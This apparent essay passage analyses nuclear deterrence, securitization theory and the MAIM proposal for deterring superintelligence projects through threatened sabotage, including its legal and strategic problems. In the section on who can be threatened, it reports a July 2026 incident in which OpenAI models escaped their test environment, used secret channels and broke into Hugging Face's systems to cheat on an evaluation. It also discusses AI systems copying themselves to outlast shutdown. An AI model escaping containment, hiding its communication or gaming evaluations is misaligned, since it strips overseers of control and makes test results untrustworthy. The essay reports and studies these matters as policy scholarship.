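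Sears thought three conditions decide which group prevails: how stable the distribution of power is, how strong the competing domestic groups are and what they want, and what leaders believe about the threat. In 1946 all three were unfavourable to international control. Only the United States had the bomb, and the Soviet Union had huge armies in the middle of Europe. The scientists who wanted control had prestige, but officials who thought in terms of national advantage outmanoeuvred them. Truman was only half convinced that control was needed, and Stalin seems never to have considered it.

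The theory fits this case well, but it is hard to tell whether the national framing caused the failure or merely accompanied it. If Stalin would have built a bomb whatever anyone said, better arguments about humanity would not have saved the Baruch Plan. Sears's first condition partly allows for this, since it concerns power and not persuasion. But with ten cases, several involving the same few governments and the same weapons, nobody can cleanly separate the effect of the framing from that of the rivalry.

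Other scholars explain such failures differently. Rabitz, a political scientist at Vilnius University, explains them through rational self-interest. When a technology is new, states are uncertain about it and have unequal capacities to exploit it, which makes robust cooperation almost impossible. The problem eases with time, but by then the technology is entrenched. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) attributes the failures to how governments think about time. Saying that humanity might end calls into question a system of sovereign states that assumes an indefinite future. Governments therefore "eternalize" the threat, treating it as something humanity can live with forever. Uchaev and Kvartalnov find that governments did this in the atomic talks of the 1940s and the climate talks of 1987 to 1992.

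Haydn Belfield, an existential risk researcher who knew Sears, had doubts about how Sears classified his cases. In his tribute *Nathan Sears* (2023), Belfield asked whether the Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success, given that the Soviet Union signed it and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. He also suggested that limits on missile defence were an excellent example of great-power consensus. That example is awkward for Sears because the two governments were relying on nuclear threats against each other when they agreed to the limits.

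Sears himself had doubts about speaking for humanity. In a message that Belfield quotes, he asked "who defines 'humanity' and for what ends?" and admitted that his work glossed over differences between communities. A government could claim to be protecting humanity while mostly protecting its own lead, as Soviet officials suspected the United States of doing with the Baruch Plan.

### Why the bomb stayed

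States failed to stop the bomb in 1946, but they could have abolished it later, when the danger was clearer. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the European Journal of International Relations, builds on Sears to explain why they haven't. A forum post by the same author, *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, summarizes the argument.

Part of the explanation is the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a new technology is easiest to control before anyone knows what harm it will do. In 1946 people disagreed about whether the bomb threatened humanity and whether it called for extraordinary measures. By the time most of them agreed that it did, armies, alliances and strategies depended on the bomb.

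The rest of the explanation is what the article calls the "tragedy of the uncommons", the tendency to neglect disasters that are rare but enormous. Many people believe that nuclear weapons make major war less frequent but far more destructive if it comes. If the chance of nuclear war is 1 percent a year, a president who serves four years runs a risk of about 4 percent, and in return may avoid a conventional war. Each government can defend the risk it takes, but over a century those risks combine into about a 63 percent chance of a catastrophe that later generations would suffer.

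Voters do little to correct this. Many Americans and Russians have told pollsters that nuclear war has a sizable chance of killing them, yet few name it among their country's main problems. Howard Schuman and his colleagues found in 1986 that people saw nuclear war as a worry for the distant future that they could do nothing about, while they saw unemployment and inflation as immediate problems.

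The article argues that the same logic could apply to AI, though less certainly. Nuclear weapons pose what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a state risk, which lasts as long as people stay in the dangerous situation. Many writers treat superintelligence as a transition risk, which ends once someone has built it safely. But if keeping AI under control takes continuous work, the danger would persist as it does with nuclear weapons, and each advance in AI might look like a reasonable gamble to the government or company making it.

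### Deterrence as a securitization of its own

In *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity's Survival*, Lewis-Jones argues that deterrence is itself a securitization and that it crowds out the securitization of humanity. He builds on Amir Lupovici, who observed that a government practicing nuclear deterrence asks the public to accept two extraordinary measures. It threatens another country with annihilation, and it leaves its own people exposed to the same fate. Both would seem monstrous in ordinary politics, but the government justifies them by describing the adversary as a threat to the nation's existence.

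Once deterrence has become routine, officials hardly need to justify it. Submarines go on patrol and budgets pass without speeches about survival. Lewis-Jones thinks this makes deterrence hard to undo, because critics have no particular claim to contest. For the same reason, he doubts that disarmament campaigns will succeed by making nuclear weapons seem less valuable or legitimate. He wants states to treat nuclear war as an emergency for humanity, and he considers extreme remedies, including a world authority with a monopoly of nuclear force.

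Lewis-Jones's argument depends on separating the physical threat of annihilation from "symbolic" threats to the state, and this distinction is its weakest part. A Soviet missile aimed at Chicago was a physical threat to the people there, and an American official who wanted to deter its launch was responding to that threat, not to a symbolic one. Lewis-Jones is more convincing about scale. Defenders of a policy that accepts some chance of a war that would destroy both countries and darken the sky over everyone else have to show that the chance is very small. He also concedes that botched disarmament could be highly destabilizing.

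### The case for mutual vulnerability

Defenders of deterrence can accept most of this history and still think it turned out well. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin argued in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) that enemies can cooperate in military matters to avoid a war neither wants. Mutual vulnerability made this cooperation easier, because a government that is sure it could retaliate does not have to match every missile its rival builds and can agree to limits without feeling exposed.

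The superpowers reached several such agreements. After the Cuban missile crisis they set up a direct communications link and, in 1963, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. In June 1967 President Johnson and McNamara met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in Glassboro, New Jersey, and urged him to limit missile defences. Kosygin saw nothing wrong with protecting one's own people, but five years later his government signed the ABM Treaty. The world's stockpile fell from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. Neither government had to stop thinking about national survival to do any of this, and people in countries without nuclear weapons also benefited.

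Defenders also point out that the great powers have not fought a major war against each other since 1945, after two world wars in the preceding 31 years. Deterrence is probably part of the reason, but the record can't prove that it is safe. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 percent a year, the world would still have had about a 45 percent chance of avoiding one for eighty years. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided on thin evidence that it was a false alarm. Lewis-Jones cites a recent series of 15 American war games about a conflict over Taiwan, three of which ended in a strategic nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of casualties.

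Rendall (2007), in *Nuclear weapons and intergenerational exploitation*, argues that even if defenders of nuclear deterrence are right that it benefits people now, it does so at the expense of later generations, which makes it exploitative in the same way as big cars and cheap flights. He recommends deep cuts instead of immediate abolition because, he argues, small arsenals should deter as well as large ones.

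### Four marks of conversion

Between 1946 and the late 1960s, then, American policy turned a danger to humanity into an instrument of national strategy. Four changes mark the conversion:

1. The referent object moves from humanity to the state.
2. The threat moves from the technology to the rival.
3. The remedy becomes threatened force.
4. States keep the danger as leverage instead of removing it.

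A policy can have some of these marks without the others. Even a policy with all four is not necessarily mistaken, since deterrence may have prevented a war, as its defenders argue.

Baruch claimed to represent the peoples of the world, whereas McNamara's calculations treated Soviet deaths as a means of preventing American ones. But mentioning national security is not enough to meet the first mark. Lewis-Jones himself thinks that humanity's survival will be protected only if states come to see it as a national interest. Better evidence is whether a policy puts the nation's survival or humanity's first when the two conflict.

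The consultants of 1946 thought no nation, including their own, could be trusted with dangerous nuclear work. Under assured destruction, American officials regarded Soviet missiles as a threat and their own, which were much the same, as protection. A country's policy shows the second mark when it treats a technology as dangerous in a rival's hands but acceptable in the country's own.

The third mark needs a qualification because Baruch's plan also included punishment. The difference lies in who may use force and under what rules. Baruch wanted states to agree in advance on penalties for offences that applied to all of them, whereas under assured destruction each government decided for itself what would provoke it and how it would respond.

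The fourth mark is the hardest to judge, since a government may keep a danger only because it sees no safe way to get rid of it. A superpower that disarmed alone in 1965 would have been at the other's mercy. But assured destruction depended on the danger. A government that managed to protect its own cities would have upset the strategy, and in 1972 both sides promised not to try.

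## Whose survival the proposal protects

Assured destruction treats the nation, rather than humanity, as the thing to protect, and the rival, rather than the technology, as the thing to fear. It is hard to say whether MAIM does the same, because Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write sometimes about states and sometimes about everyone. A government that protected its own people from an uncontrolled superintelligence would also usually protect everyone else.

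### The language of the proposal

Hendrycks and colleagues write that superintelligence is "inescapably a matter of national security". One chart in their paper lists loss of control among the threats to national security, and another places loss of control over an intelligence recursion under the deterrence of rival states. Hendrycks and Khoja restated the argument in September 2025, writing that capable nations would probably threaten to sabotage AI projects they saw as imminent threats to "their survival", meaning the nations' own. The strategy also aims to keep the West at the forefront of AI. Varun Krovi, of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, urged policymakers to adopt it "to ensure U.S. leadership, and to guarantee a beneficial global future".

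The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, used very different language in May 2023. Its one-sentence Statement on AI Risk began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranked the danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement mentions no country or adversary. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify it as macrosecuritization because it presents AI as a threat to humanity's existence and calls for urgent action. Less than two years later, the center's newsletter introduced readers to a strategy built around national security.

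The change is real but easy to exaggerate. The 2023 statement is a single sentence and proposes no remedy, so governments could make preventing extinction a global priority by signing a treaty or by sabotaging each other's datacenters. Hendrycks and colleagues quote the statement in full in their paper's first reference, so they evidently don't think they have abandoned it. They also write of "omnicide", the killing of everyone, and of "human security".

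The phrase "human security" is weaker evidence of concern for humanity as a whole than it seems. Belfield's *Nathan Sears* explains that scholars use it to mean the security of individual citizens, and that Sears wanted a third term, "existential security", alongside human and national security, for the survival of humanity as a whole. Hobson's *Existential security* (2023) describes how Sears distinguished the two established ideas by their scale and by what each is meant to protect. A government can improve human security by giving its citizens clean water, without considering the species.

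The risk tolerance that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend is better evidence. Before the first nuclear test, Manhattan Project physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly decided that work should stop if the chance was worse than about three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues want a similar standard for superintelligence. A government that cared only about beating its rivals would have no reason to be so strict.

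Hendrycks and colleagues also advise the United States against seeking a monopoly. In the questions and answers attached to their paper, they distance themselves from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had urged America to seek one. Someone who cared only about American interests might give the same advice, since they argue that rivals would wreck the attempt. American interests alone less easily explain why they end by hoping that several states will supervise a slow recursion together and share the benefits.

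Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that the effects of securitization depend mainly on how a government describes the threat and what it does about it. This is a reason not to read too much into whether a text mentions the nation or humanity. A government that fears AI-designed bioweapons for its own citizens' sake may require developers to limit what their models can do in biology, which would also make people in other countries safer. They point out that the United States gave up its biological weapons to reduce the risk that adversaries would acquire them, and that governments negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention only later. National security arguments can lead to protection for everyone if officials fear the technology, but are likely to undermine it if officials are mostly trying to defeat a rival.

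### Describing a rivalry or creating one

Gideon Futerman made this case in *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024). Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm, had argued in "Situational Awareness" that superintelligence was close and that the United States had to build it first through a government project. Futerman counted 31 mentions of "national security" in the essay and six of "humanity". Of its seven uses of "existential", three described a race with China and only one clearly described AI's danger to humanity.

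Futerman's main objection was that Aschenbrenner was helping to create the rivalry he claimed to describe. Once officials believe that their country's survival depends on having the best AI, they will race even if no one is racing against them. The Manhattan Project continued after Germany's bomb programme had failed, and in the late 1950s American officials feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist. Futerman also thought a superintelligence project would be so expensive that no government would pay for it unless it was persuaded that national survival was at stake. Aschenbrenner's warning could therefore bring the danger closer. It would also lead governments to make decisions in secret, with less influence from safety researchers, and make a moratorium or a joint international project much harder to agree on.

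Futerman wrote this the year before Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed MAIM, and much of it doesn't fit their plan, which is meant to make winning impossible. Aschenbrenner wanted one country to win. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) does not count MAIM as a form of racing, because mutual deterrence would slow a state's own AI development along with its rival's. The paper suggests that MAIM assumes a kind of defensive realism, the theory that states want above all to survive and be secure.

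Futerman anticipated part of MAIM. He reasoned that if superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence, other nuclear powers might attack before anyone finished building it. States that understood this might see the race as unwinnable and agree to stop, provided that they could monitor each other and that "an implicit threat of force" supported the agreement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on much the same threat. But Futerman wanted governments to put the shared danger above their rivalry, while MAIM is meant to work even if they never do.

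Other parts of his argument do apply. A government that takes MAIM seriously must prepare to attack its rivals' datacenters and expect them to attack its own. Each side will discover some of the other's preparations and treat them as evidence of hostility. Intelligence agencies and cyber commands would also make many of the judgments about which projects were dangerous, and they don't usually explain their judgments in public. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections and clear rules for escalation to limit the suspicion. That might work, but a government could adopt the threats in a week and still be arguing about the inspections years later.

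Futerman also argued, less convincingly, that national securitization was dangerous by definition if it led to macrosecuritization failure, because Sears had defined failure as a response too weak to remove or reduce the danger. When a commenter objected that definitions can't prove facts about the world, Futerman agreed that he had put it poorly. The definition could also help MAIM's defenders. If mutual threats prevented anyone from building an uncontrolled superintelligence, states would have reduced the danger, even if each had acted selfishly.

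No published study appears to apply securitization theory to MAIM. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* applies it to AI policy in general, and Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, uses it to distinguish commercial AI from systems that states build for military and intelligence purposes. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells don't discuss MAIM, but they mention that states might bomb a rival's datacenters if the rival came close to building transformative AI. They regard this as an extreme consequence of national securitization, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues think the prospect of such attacks could keep the peace.

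The nearest thing to a study of MAIM is Anton Leicht's essay *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, published about a week after the proposal. Leicht uses "securitisation" loosely, for any transfer of decisions about AI from companies and civilian officials to the national security establishment. He does not ask whose survival anyone is invoking. He objects that MAIM assumes this transfer will happen, and argues that such predictions can be self-fulfilling. Companies and policy groups that expect the change rewrite their proposals in the language of security, until few people still ask whether it is a good idea. Leicht thinks the change would be very hard to reverse, because by then companies would have defence contracts to protect and the Pentagon would have a budget.

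Leicht also suggests why people worried about extinction might talk about national security. He expected Republicans in Washington to be reluctant to regulate a commercial technology, but perhaps more willing to make a strategic one safe. Safety advocates therefore had an incentive to present AI as strategic. Companies that sell AI to the military had their own incentive to do so, and Leicht notes that Wang's company, Scale AI, had recently won a major defence contract. None of this proves what Hendrycks, Schmidt or Wang believed. But advocates who choose an argument because it will persuade officials can't control what the officials conclude from it. Loss of control is a reason to restrain American laboratories as well as Chinese ones, but officials may instead conclude that China is the threat and see a reason to restrain only Chinese laboratories.

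### When the two dangers come apart

A rival's AI project usually threatens both domination and a loss of control, so it is hard to tell which danger matters more under MAIM. In three hypothetical cases, the two dangers do not occur together.

| Project | Does fear of domination justify stopping it? | Does fear of losing control? | Who would sabotage it under MAIM? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival's safe project | Yes | No | The rival's rivals |
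| An ally's reckless project | No | Yes | Uncertain |
| One's own reckless project | No | Yes | Foreign rivals only |

Suppose an American project could convince everyone, including the Chinese government, that the chance of losing control was below Compton's three in a million. The project would still give the United States a strategic monopoly, so under MAIM China would have a reason to sabotage it, but that reason could hardly be preventing extinction. Someone who cared only about human survival might prefer to let the safe project finish, because sabotaging it could give a careless competitor time to catch up.

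Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that survival is not all that matters to humanity. About 96 percent of people live outside the United States, and a US monopoly that nobody could ever challenge would leave them dependent on the goodwill of a government they can't vote out. That is a serious reason to oppose it. But many people would disagree about how much danger to accept to keep power divided, while far fewer would disagree about preventing extinction. If domination alone can justify an attack, MAIM protects the independence of states as well as the survival of the people in them.

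If a British laboratory were about to start a recursion with almost no safeguards, Americans would have little reason to fear British domination, but an accident there would be as deadly to them as one in Beijing. In the original proposal, the states that sabotage projects are always "rivals", so it is unclear what America would do in this case. Hendrycks and Khoja later partly filled this gap by arguing that a recursion would alarm a state's allies too.

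The United States has sometimes coerced its allies and sometimes made exceptions for them. In 1956 it forced Britain to withdraw from Suez by refusing to support the pound, which shows that governments can put severe pressure on allies without sabotage. But in the late 1960s it came to tolerate Israel's undeclared nuclear weapons while asking most other countries to forgo them. An American president might well stop a British AI laboratory, but would probably give it more time and benefit of the doubt than a Chinese laboratory.

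The hardest case is a government's own reckless project. A policy to protect humanity would require the government to stop the project even if no one threatened to attack it. Under MAIM, the pressure to stop comes mainly from abroad. Hendrycks and colleagues do warn that a hurried recursion could escape control, but much of their case against a bid for monopoly is that it would fail in practice. That argument would give a president who thought he had solved the practical problems less reason to hold back.

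Officials may also find it hard to see their own project as a threat. Max draws on construal-level theory, a psychological theory that people think abstractly about distant things and concretely about close ones. An American official can visit an American laboratory, meet the engineers and read their safety plans, but he is likely to think of a Chinese laboratory simply as China. He may then see the American project as a technical problem and the Chinese one as a menace, even if both have the same chance of disaster.

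MAIM's defenders can reasonably reply that every state is some other state's rival. If all of them are ready to sabotage reckless projects abroad, no reckless project is exempt, even one whose own government can't see the danger. Unlike a demand that only China stop, this rule applies to everyone. But it protects humanity only if each project has a rival that can detect it and is strong enough to disable it. A joint American and Chinese project might have no such rival, and Hendrycks and colleagues hope MAIM will lead to roughly that kind of project. Everyone else's safety would then depend on how much risk the partners were willing to take.

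### How much risk would a government accept?

Whose losses a government counts affects whether racing to superintelligence looks worthwhile to it. Suppose winning the race is worth W to the government, losing control of the system is worth −X, and staying out of the race is worth nothing. If the chance of losing control is p, racing has an expected value of (1 − p)W − pX, so it is better than staying out as long as p is below W/(W + X).

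Suppose W is 100. If the government counts only its own country's losses and puts them at 500, racing has a positive expected value when the risk is below 100/600, or about 17 percent. If it counts everyone's losses and puts them at 5,000, the risk must be below 100/5,100, or about 2 percent. At a risk of 10 percent, the government expects to gain 40 by racing if it counts only its own country's losses, and to lose 410 if it counts everyone's.

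The tenfold difference applies to a country with a tenth of the world's people. The United States has about 4 percent, so if losses are proportional to population, the limit falls below 1 percent when everyone's losses are included. Even that limit favors the racing country, because it includes the winner's gain but not what other countries would lose by being dominated.

Fear of a rival raises the limit. Suppose the government is certain that if it holds back, a rival will win safely. If staying out is then worth −100 instead of zero, racing is the better choice whenever the risk is below 200/600, or 33 percent. The government will accept twice the risk because of what it believes about its rival, even though the technology is no safer than before. Futerman feared that Aschenbrenner's essay would have this effect. The result depends heavily on the assumption that the rival would win safely,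 since a government that thought its rival was also likely to lose control would have less to gain from getting there first.

Many people in the field put the danger between these limits. *We're all going to die?* (Gunitsky, 2026) collects estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity, as they stood in September 2026. The head of alignment science at Anthropic gave 10 percent, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton 10 to 20 percent, Elon Musk 20 percent, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, 10 to 25 percent. These estimates are for AI as a whole, so they don't give the risk of any particular project. But in this example, a government that counted only national losses would go ahead with a project that carried a 10 percent risk, while one that counted everyone's losses would not.

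Gunitsky, a political scientist who sat on Sears's dissertation committee, warns against treating such figures like lottery odds. There are no past cases for calculating the chance of extinction by AI, so the percentages are only measures of how confident particular people are. Compton's standard has the same problem. Physicists could use theory to calculate whether nitrogen would burn, but no one has a comparable theory of how a superintelligence would behave, so no one could show that a project met a limit of three in a million.

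Still, the choice of that limit suggests that Hendrycks and colleagues are counting more than one country's losses. For the formula to produce three in a million with W at 100, the harm from losing control would have to be about 33 million, more than 6,000 times the figure used here for everyone's losses. One country's casualties could not add up to that number, which makes sense only if extinction is vastly worse than any national defeat, perhaps because it would also prevent all later generations from existing.

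Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, compare today's debate with the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found modern risk analysis after working on the Manhattan Project. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, or a yearly risk of one in 10,000 for each person, which is about the level of risk people accept in everyday life. Compton's figure is about 33 times lower, though it is a single risk that everyone would run at once. The 17 percent that a self-interested government would accept in the example is 1,700 times Starr's limit.

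Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organizations use talk of an arms race and extinction to loosen the risk limits that engineers developed during the Cold War. That criticism doesn't fit Hendrycks and colleagues, whose limit is far stricter than Starr's. The complaint about who decides whether a risk is acceptable is more relevant. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate a risk and let others judge whether to accept it. If a few governments supervised a recursion under Compton's standard, most people exposed to the risk would have had no say in accepting it.

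MAIM could also change a selfish government's decision without changing whose losses it counts. The government in the earlier example expects to gain 40 from a project with a 10 percent risk. If sabotage would leave it with no superintelligence and 20 in wasted spending, it will hold back when it thinks the chance of sabotage is above two-thirds. If the project has only a 1 percent risk, the government expects to gain 94, and the chance of sabotage has to exceed 82 percent to stop it. The threat is therefore least effective against the safest projects, which is what someone concerned with human survival would want. But rivals who fear domination would have no reason to threaten the safer project any less.

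### Who can be threatened

Gunitsky doubts that nuclear theory helps much in understanding AI, because deterrence requires an opponent with something to lose. In his account, nuclear weapons turned every country into a hostage. He asks what a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, could offer "as collateral". It has no territory, population or industry, and no voters who might punish it for starting a war.

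Gunitsky's example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of the restricted environment where the company was testing them. They communicated over secret channels and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Gunitsky asks how anyone could have deterred them beforehand. A threat to switch such a system off would deter it only if it expected the punishment and cared about continuing to exist. Some of the models didn't seem to expect any punishment, and a system that can copy itself to another server may lose little when one machine is shut down.

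Hendrycks and colleagues want to deter governments, which have plenty to lose, from building dangerous AI systems, not to deter the systems themselves. Gunitsky's argument therefore doesn't refute MAIM, but it does show a limit on what MAIM can do about loss of control. Threatening a government may persuade it not to start a recursion, but it won't bring back a system that has already escaped. Sabotage might still help, since a missile can destroy a datacenter even if the system inside can't be deterred, but by then the system might also be running somewhere else.

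MAIM is so concerned with rivals partly because it relies on threats, which have to be directed at people who can be hurt, as Baruch's were in 1946. The focus on rival states doesn't prove that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear China more than AI, but it does make their remedy better suited to a deliberate bid for power than to an accident. A laboratory might automate its research gradually and start a recursion without anyone deciding to, and a threat can't deter officials from something they don't know they are doing.

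Gunitsky thinks a better comparison is the problem of controlling an army. A ruler needs an army strong enough to defend the country, but such an army is also strong enough to overthrow him. Autocrats who fear a coup promote loyal officers over competent ones and divide up the chain of command, accepting that their armies will get worse at fighting other countries. Similarly, the restrictions that make an AI system safer also make it less useful. A government would accept the weaker system if it feared its own AI most, but would be tempted to remove the restrictions if it feared its rivals most.

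## Whether threatening sabotage is self-defence or coercion

A government that fears its rivals more than its own AI can threaten them with force, which is the third mark of a shared danger turned into national strategy. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organization RAND objected to MAIM in March 2025, describing threats to sabotage superintelligence projects as "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja replied that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression". In their view, the state that pursues total dominance is the coercive one, and a rival that threatens to sabotage its project is trying to maintain some balance of power.

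The two sides partly disagree about what "coercive" means. Strategists use the word for any attempt to change someone's behaviour by threatening harm, even when the threat is justified, so a shopkeeper who points a gun at a robber coerces him in self-defence. The RAND critics may have meant little more than that. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* later summarized their commentary without accusing anyone of aggression. His objections mostly concern whether the threat would work and the danger of two countries promising to start a war over ambiguous evidence.

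MAIM, unlike Baruch's plan, would let each government decide for itself when to use force, so the justification for using it depends heavily on the claim of self-defence.

### The position of a state that is losing

The claim is strongest for a state that has fallen behind. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race between a leader and a follower, contrasts the follower's position with that of a nuclear power in the Cold War. Suppose a state is considering a surprise attack on its rival's nuclear weapons. The attack has a probability π of destroying them all, failure brings retaliation that costs D, and the attempt costs I either way. The attack is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than

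V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

If I is 10, D is 1,000 and the chance of success is 10 percent, the prize has to be worth more than 9,100, about nine times the damage from retaliation. A state whose weapons would survive can therefore wait, because its rival has no good reason to attack.

In the model, a follower in the AI race has no such protection, because the leader will either dominate it completely or ruin them both. A government in that position could want to interfere even if it had no ambitions of its own.

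But the model assumes complete domination without showing that it would happen. In his contribution to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would not give a state a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons. The attacker could never test its plan under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its launchers at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed follower might lose a lot of wealth and influence, but nobody could safely invade it.

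Mueller, one of the three RAND critics, observes in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe. Fear of a disarming strike could lead to a preventive attack even if the strike were technically impossible. This explains well why a government might resort to sabotage, but a sincere fear can still be mistaken, and an attack based on a mistaken fear would still kill people working in the datacenter.

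In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the philosopher Michael Walzer set three conditions for striking first: a manifest intent to injure, active preparation that makes the intent dangerous, and a situation in which waiting greatly increases the risk. If a recursion could end in a strategic monopoly, waiting would increase the risk, and the recursion might count as preparation. Intent is harder to establish, because a company might start a recursion to sell better software, and nobody intends to lose control of an AI system. Hendrycks and Khoja in effect drop the intent requirement when they argue that no state can trust a rival's promise to use superintelligence peacefully. Defence ministries often reason this way, but the same reasoning would justify attacking almost any country about to become much stronger.

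### Stopping a project that is already running

A threat to sabotage a recursion is deterrence as long as the recursion hasn't begun. Hendrycks and Khoja note that most frontier AI companies are planning for one, and a laboratory will probably hand its research over to AI in stages. Suppose engineers approve every experiment this year, one in ten next year and one in a thousand the year after. A rival that discovers this in the third year is too late to prevent the start, so it has to demand that the laboratory return to its old way of working, which is compellence.

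Hendrycks and Khoja also say that if a state ignores the threat and races anyway, other states should use "escalating interventions" to show their growing discomfort, while demanding transparency and negotiations. This too would be compellence. They add that deterrence could pressure reluctant states into "stabilizing win-win arrangements", though a state that agrees only under threat may not believe it benefits.

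Many deterrent threats turn into compellence when they fail, as when an alliance has to expel an invader it could not deter. Everyone can see the invasion that the alliance is trying to reverse, whereas a government accused of letting its laboratories automate too much could say that nothing had changed since last month, and that claim might be nearly true.

### How early is too early?

The length of a recursion determines whether a maiming attack would be preemptive or preventive. David Abecassis, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected to MAIM because a recursion might last only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that most projections range from months to years. Their answer makes sabotage look more feasible but harder to call preemptive.

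Suppose a recursion would take 18 months to produce a superintelligence. An attack in the first month would come 17 months before the danger it was meant to prevent. By month 17 the danger would be imminent, but by then the project might have AI systems good enough to defend it, or copies in other places. So a state that wants its attack to succeed has to launch it early, while its claim of self-defence is still weak.

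Hendrycks and Khoja call their approach "AI preemption". The original paper's term, "preventive sabotage", better fits most of the attacks they have in mind.

### What the law allows

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter prohibits states from using or threatening force against one another. The Security Council can authorize force, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". In a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice reasoned that if a use of force would be illegal, so is the threat to use it. MAIM's threat of sabotage therefore raises a legal question even if its defenders hope never to carry it out.

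Many governments accept that a state may use force in self-defence when an attack is about to happen. The usual standard comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces burned in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, wrote that Britain had to show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Sabotaging a superintelligence project that was still a year from completion would not meet that standard.

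Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war". Current law gives this claim little support. In its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice found no general rule that limits a country's armaments, apart from limits the country has accepted, and no treaty limits superintelligence.

One of the two better legal arguments for MAIM is that whether a threat counts as imminent should depend on whether the victim will get another chance to act. Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, included this among the relevant factors in 2012, and it suits a technology that could make its owner invulnerable. But Israel relied on similar reasoning when it bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981. It wanted to strike before the reactor was running, because bombing it later could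 have spread radioactive material. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack.

The other argument rests on the 1996 opinion, in which the judges could not decide whether a state might lawfully use nuclear weapons in self-defence when its survival was at stake. If a threat to survival can excuse using nuclear weapons, it might also excuse wrecking a datacenter. This is a legal form of securitization, because survival overrides the ordinary rules. However, the judges were considering a state that already had the right to defend itself, and a state whose rival is merely building something does not obviously have that right.

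Lawyers disagree about whether the mildest sabotage, such as a cyberattack that spoils a training run but breaks no equipment, is a use of force, though it could still be unlawful interference in another country's affairs. Hendrycks and Khoja count it as an advantage that MAIM works even when nobody can trace the sabotage. But Article 51 requires states to report acts of self-defence to the Security Council, and a government can't easily justify an attack that it denies having made.

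Self-defence must also be necessary, so a state has to consider milder options. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a lagging country could steal its rival's models or keep relying on its nuclear deterrent. Mazarr wants the United States and China to formally promise not to preempt each other's AI progress. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry more resilient, so that an attack on it would accomplish less.

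These options are more attractive to Washington than to Beijing. Mazarr would combine his promises with continued American investment in AI and with hidden, dispersed and hardened facilities. To Beijing, this might look like a fortified American project racing ahead, which Hendrycks and Khoja expect no rival to tolerate. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) addresses the same problem, using the word "trampling" for the possibility that the United States would exploit a decisive advantage in AI to destroy another country's independence. The more convincingly the leading country could rule that out, the weaker a lagging country's case for sabotage would be.

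The force used must also be proportionate. A cyberattack that halts a training run is easier to justify than a missile strike that kills workers. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes. Governments would then have only the option that is hardest to justify.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as officials learn what superintelligence could do. They may be right, because customary law develops from what states do and what other states accept.

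### The Iranian cases

The comparison is with Iran's nuclear programme, which the United States and its ally Israel have attacked both secretly and openly.

Stuxnet, a computer worm that researchers discovered in 2010, made uranium centrifuges at Natanz spin at damaging speeds while their operators saw normal readings. It probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Journalists traced it to the United States and Israel, which have never officially admitted responsibility. Because the damage looked like ordinary breakdowns, Iran did not know at first that anyone was trying to influence it. Schelling distinguished coercion from brute force, which gets its result without the victim's cooperation, and in its early stages Stuxnet was brute force. The *Tallinn Manual* (2013), a study of how international law applies to cyberattacks, reports that its experts agreed Stuxnet was a use of force but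 disagreed about whether it was serious enough to count as an armed attack.

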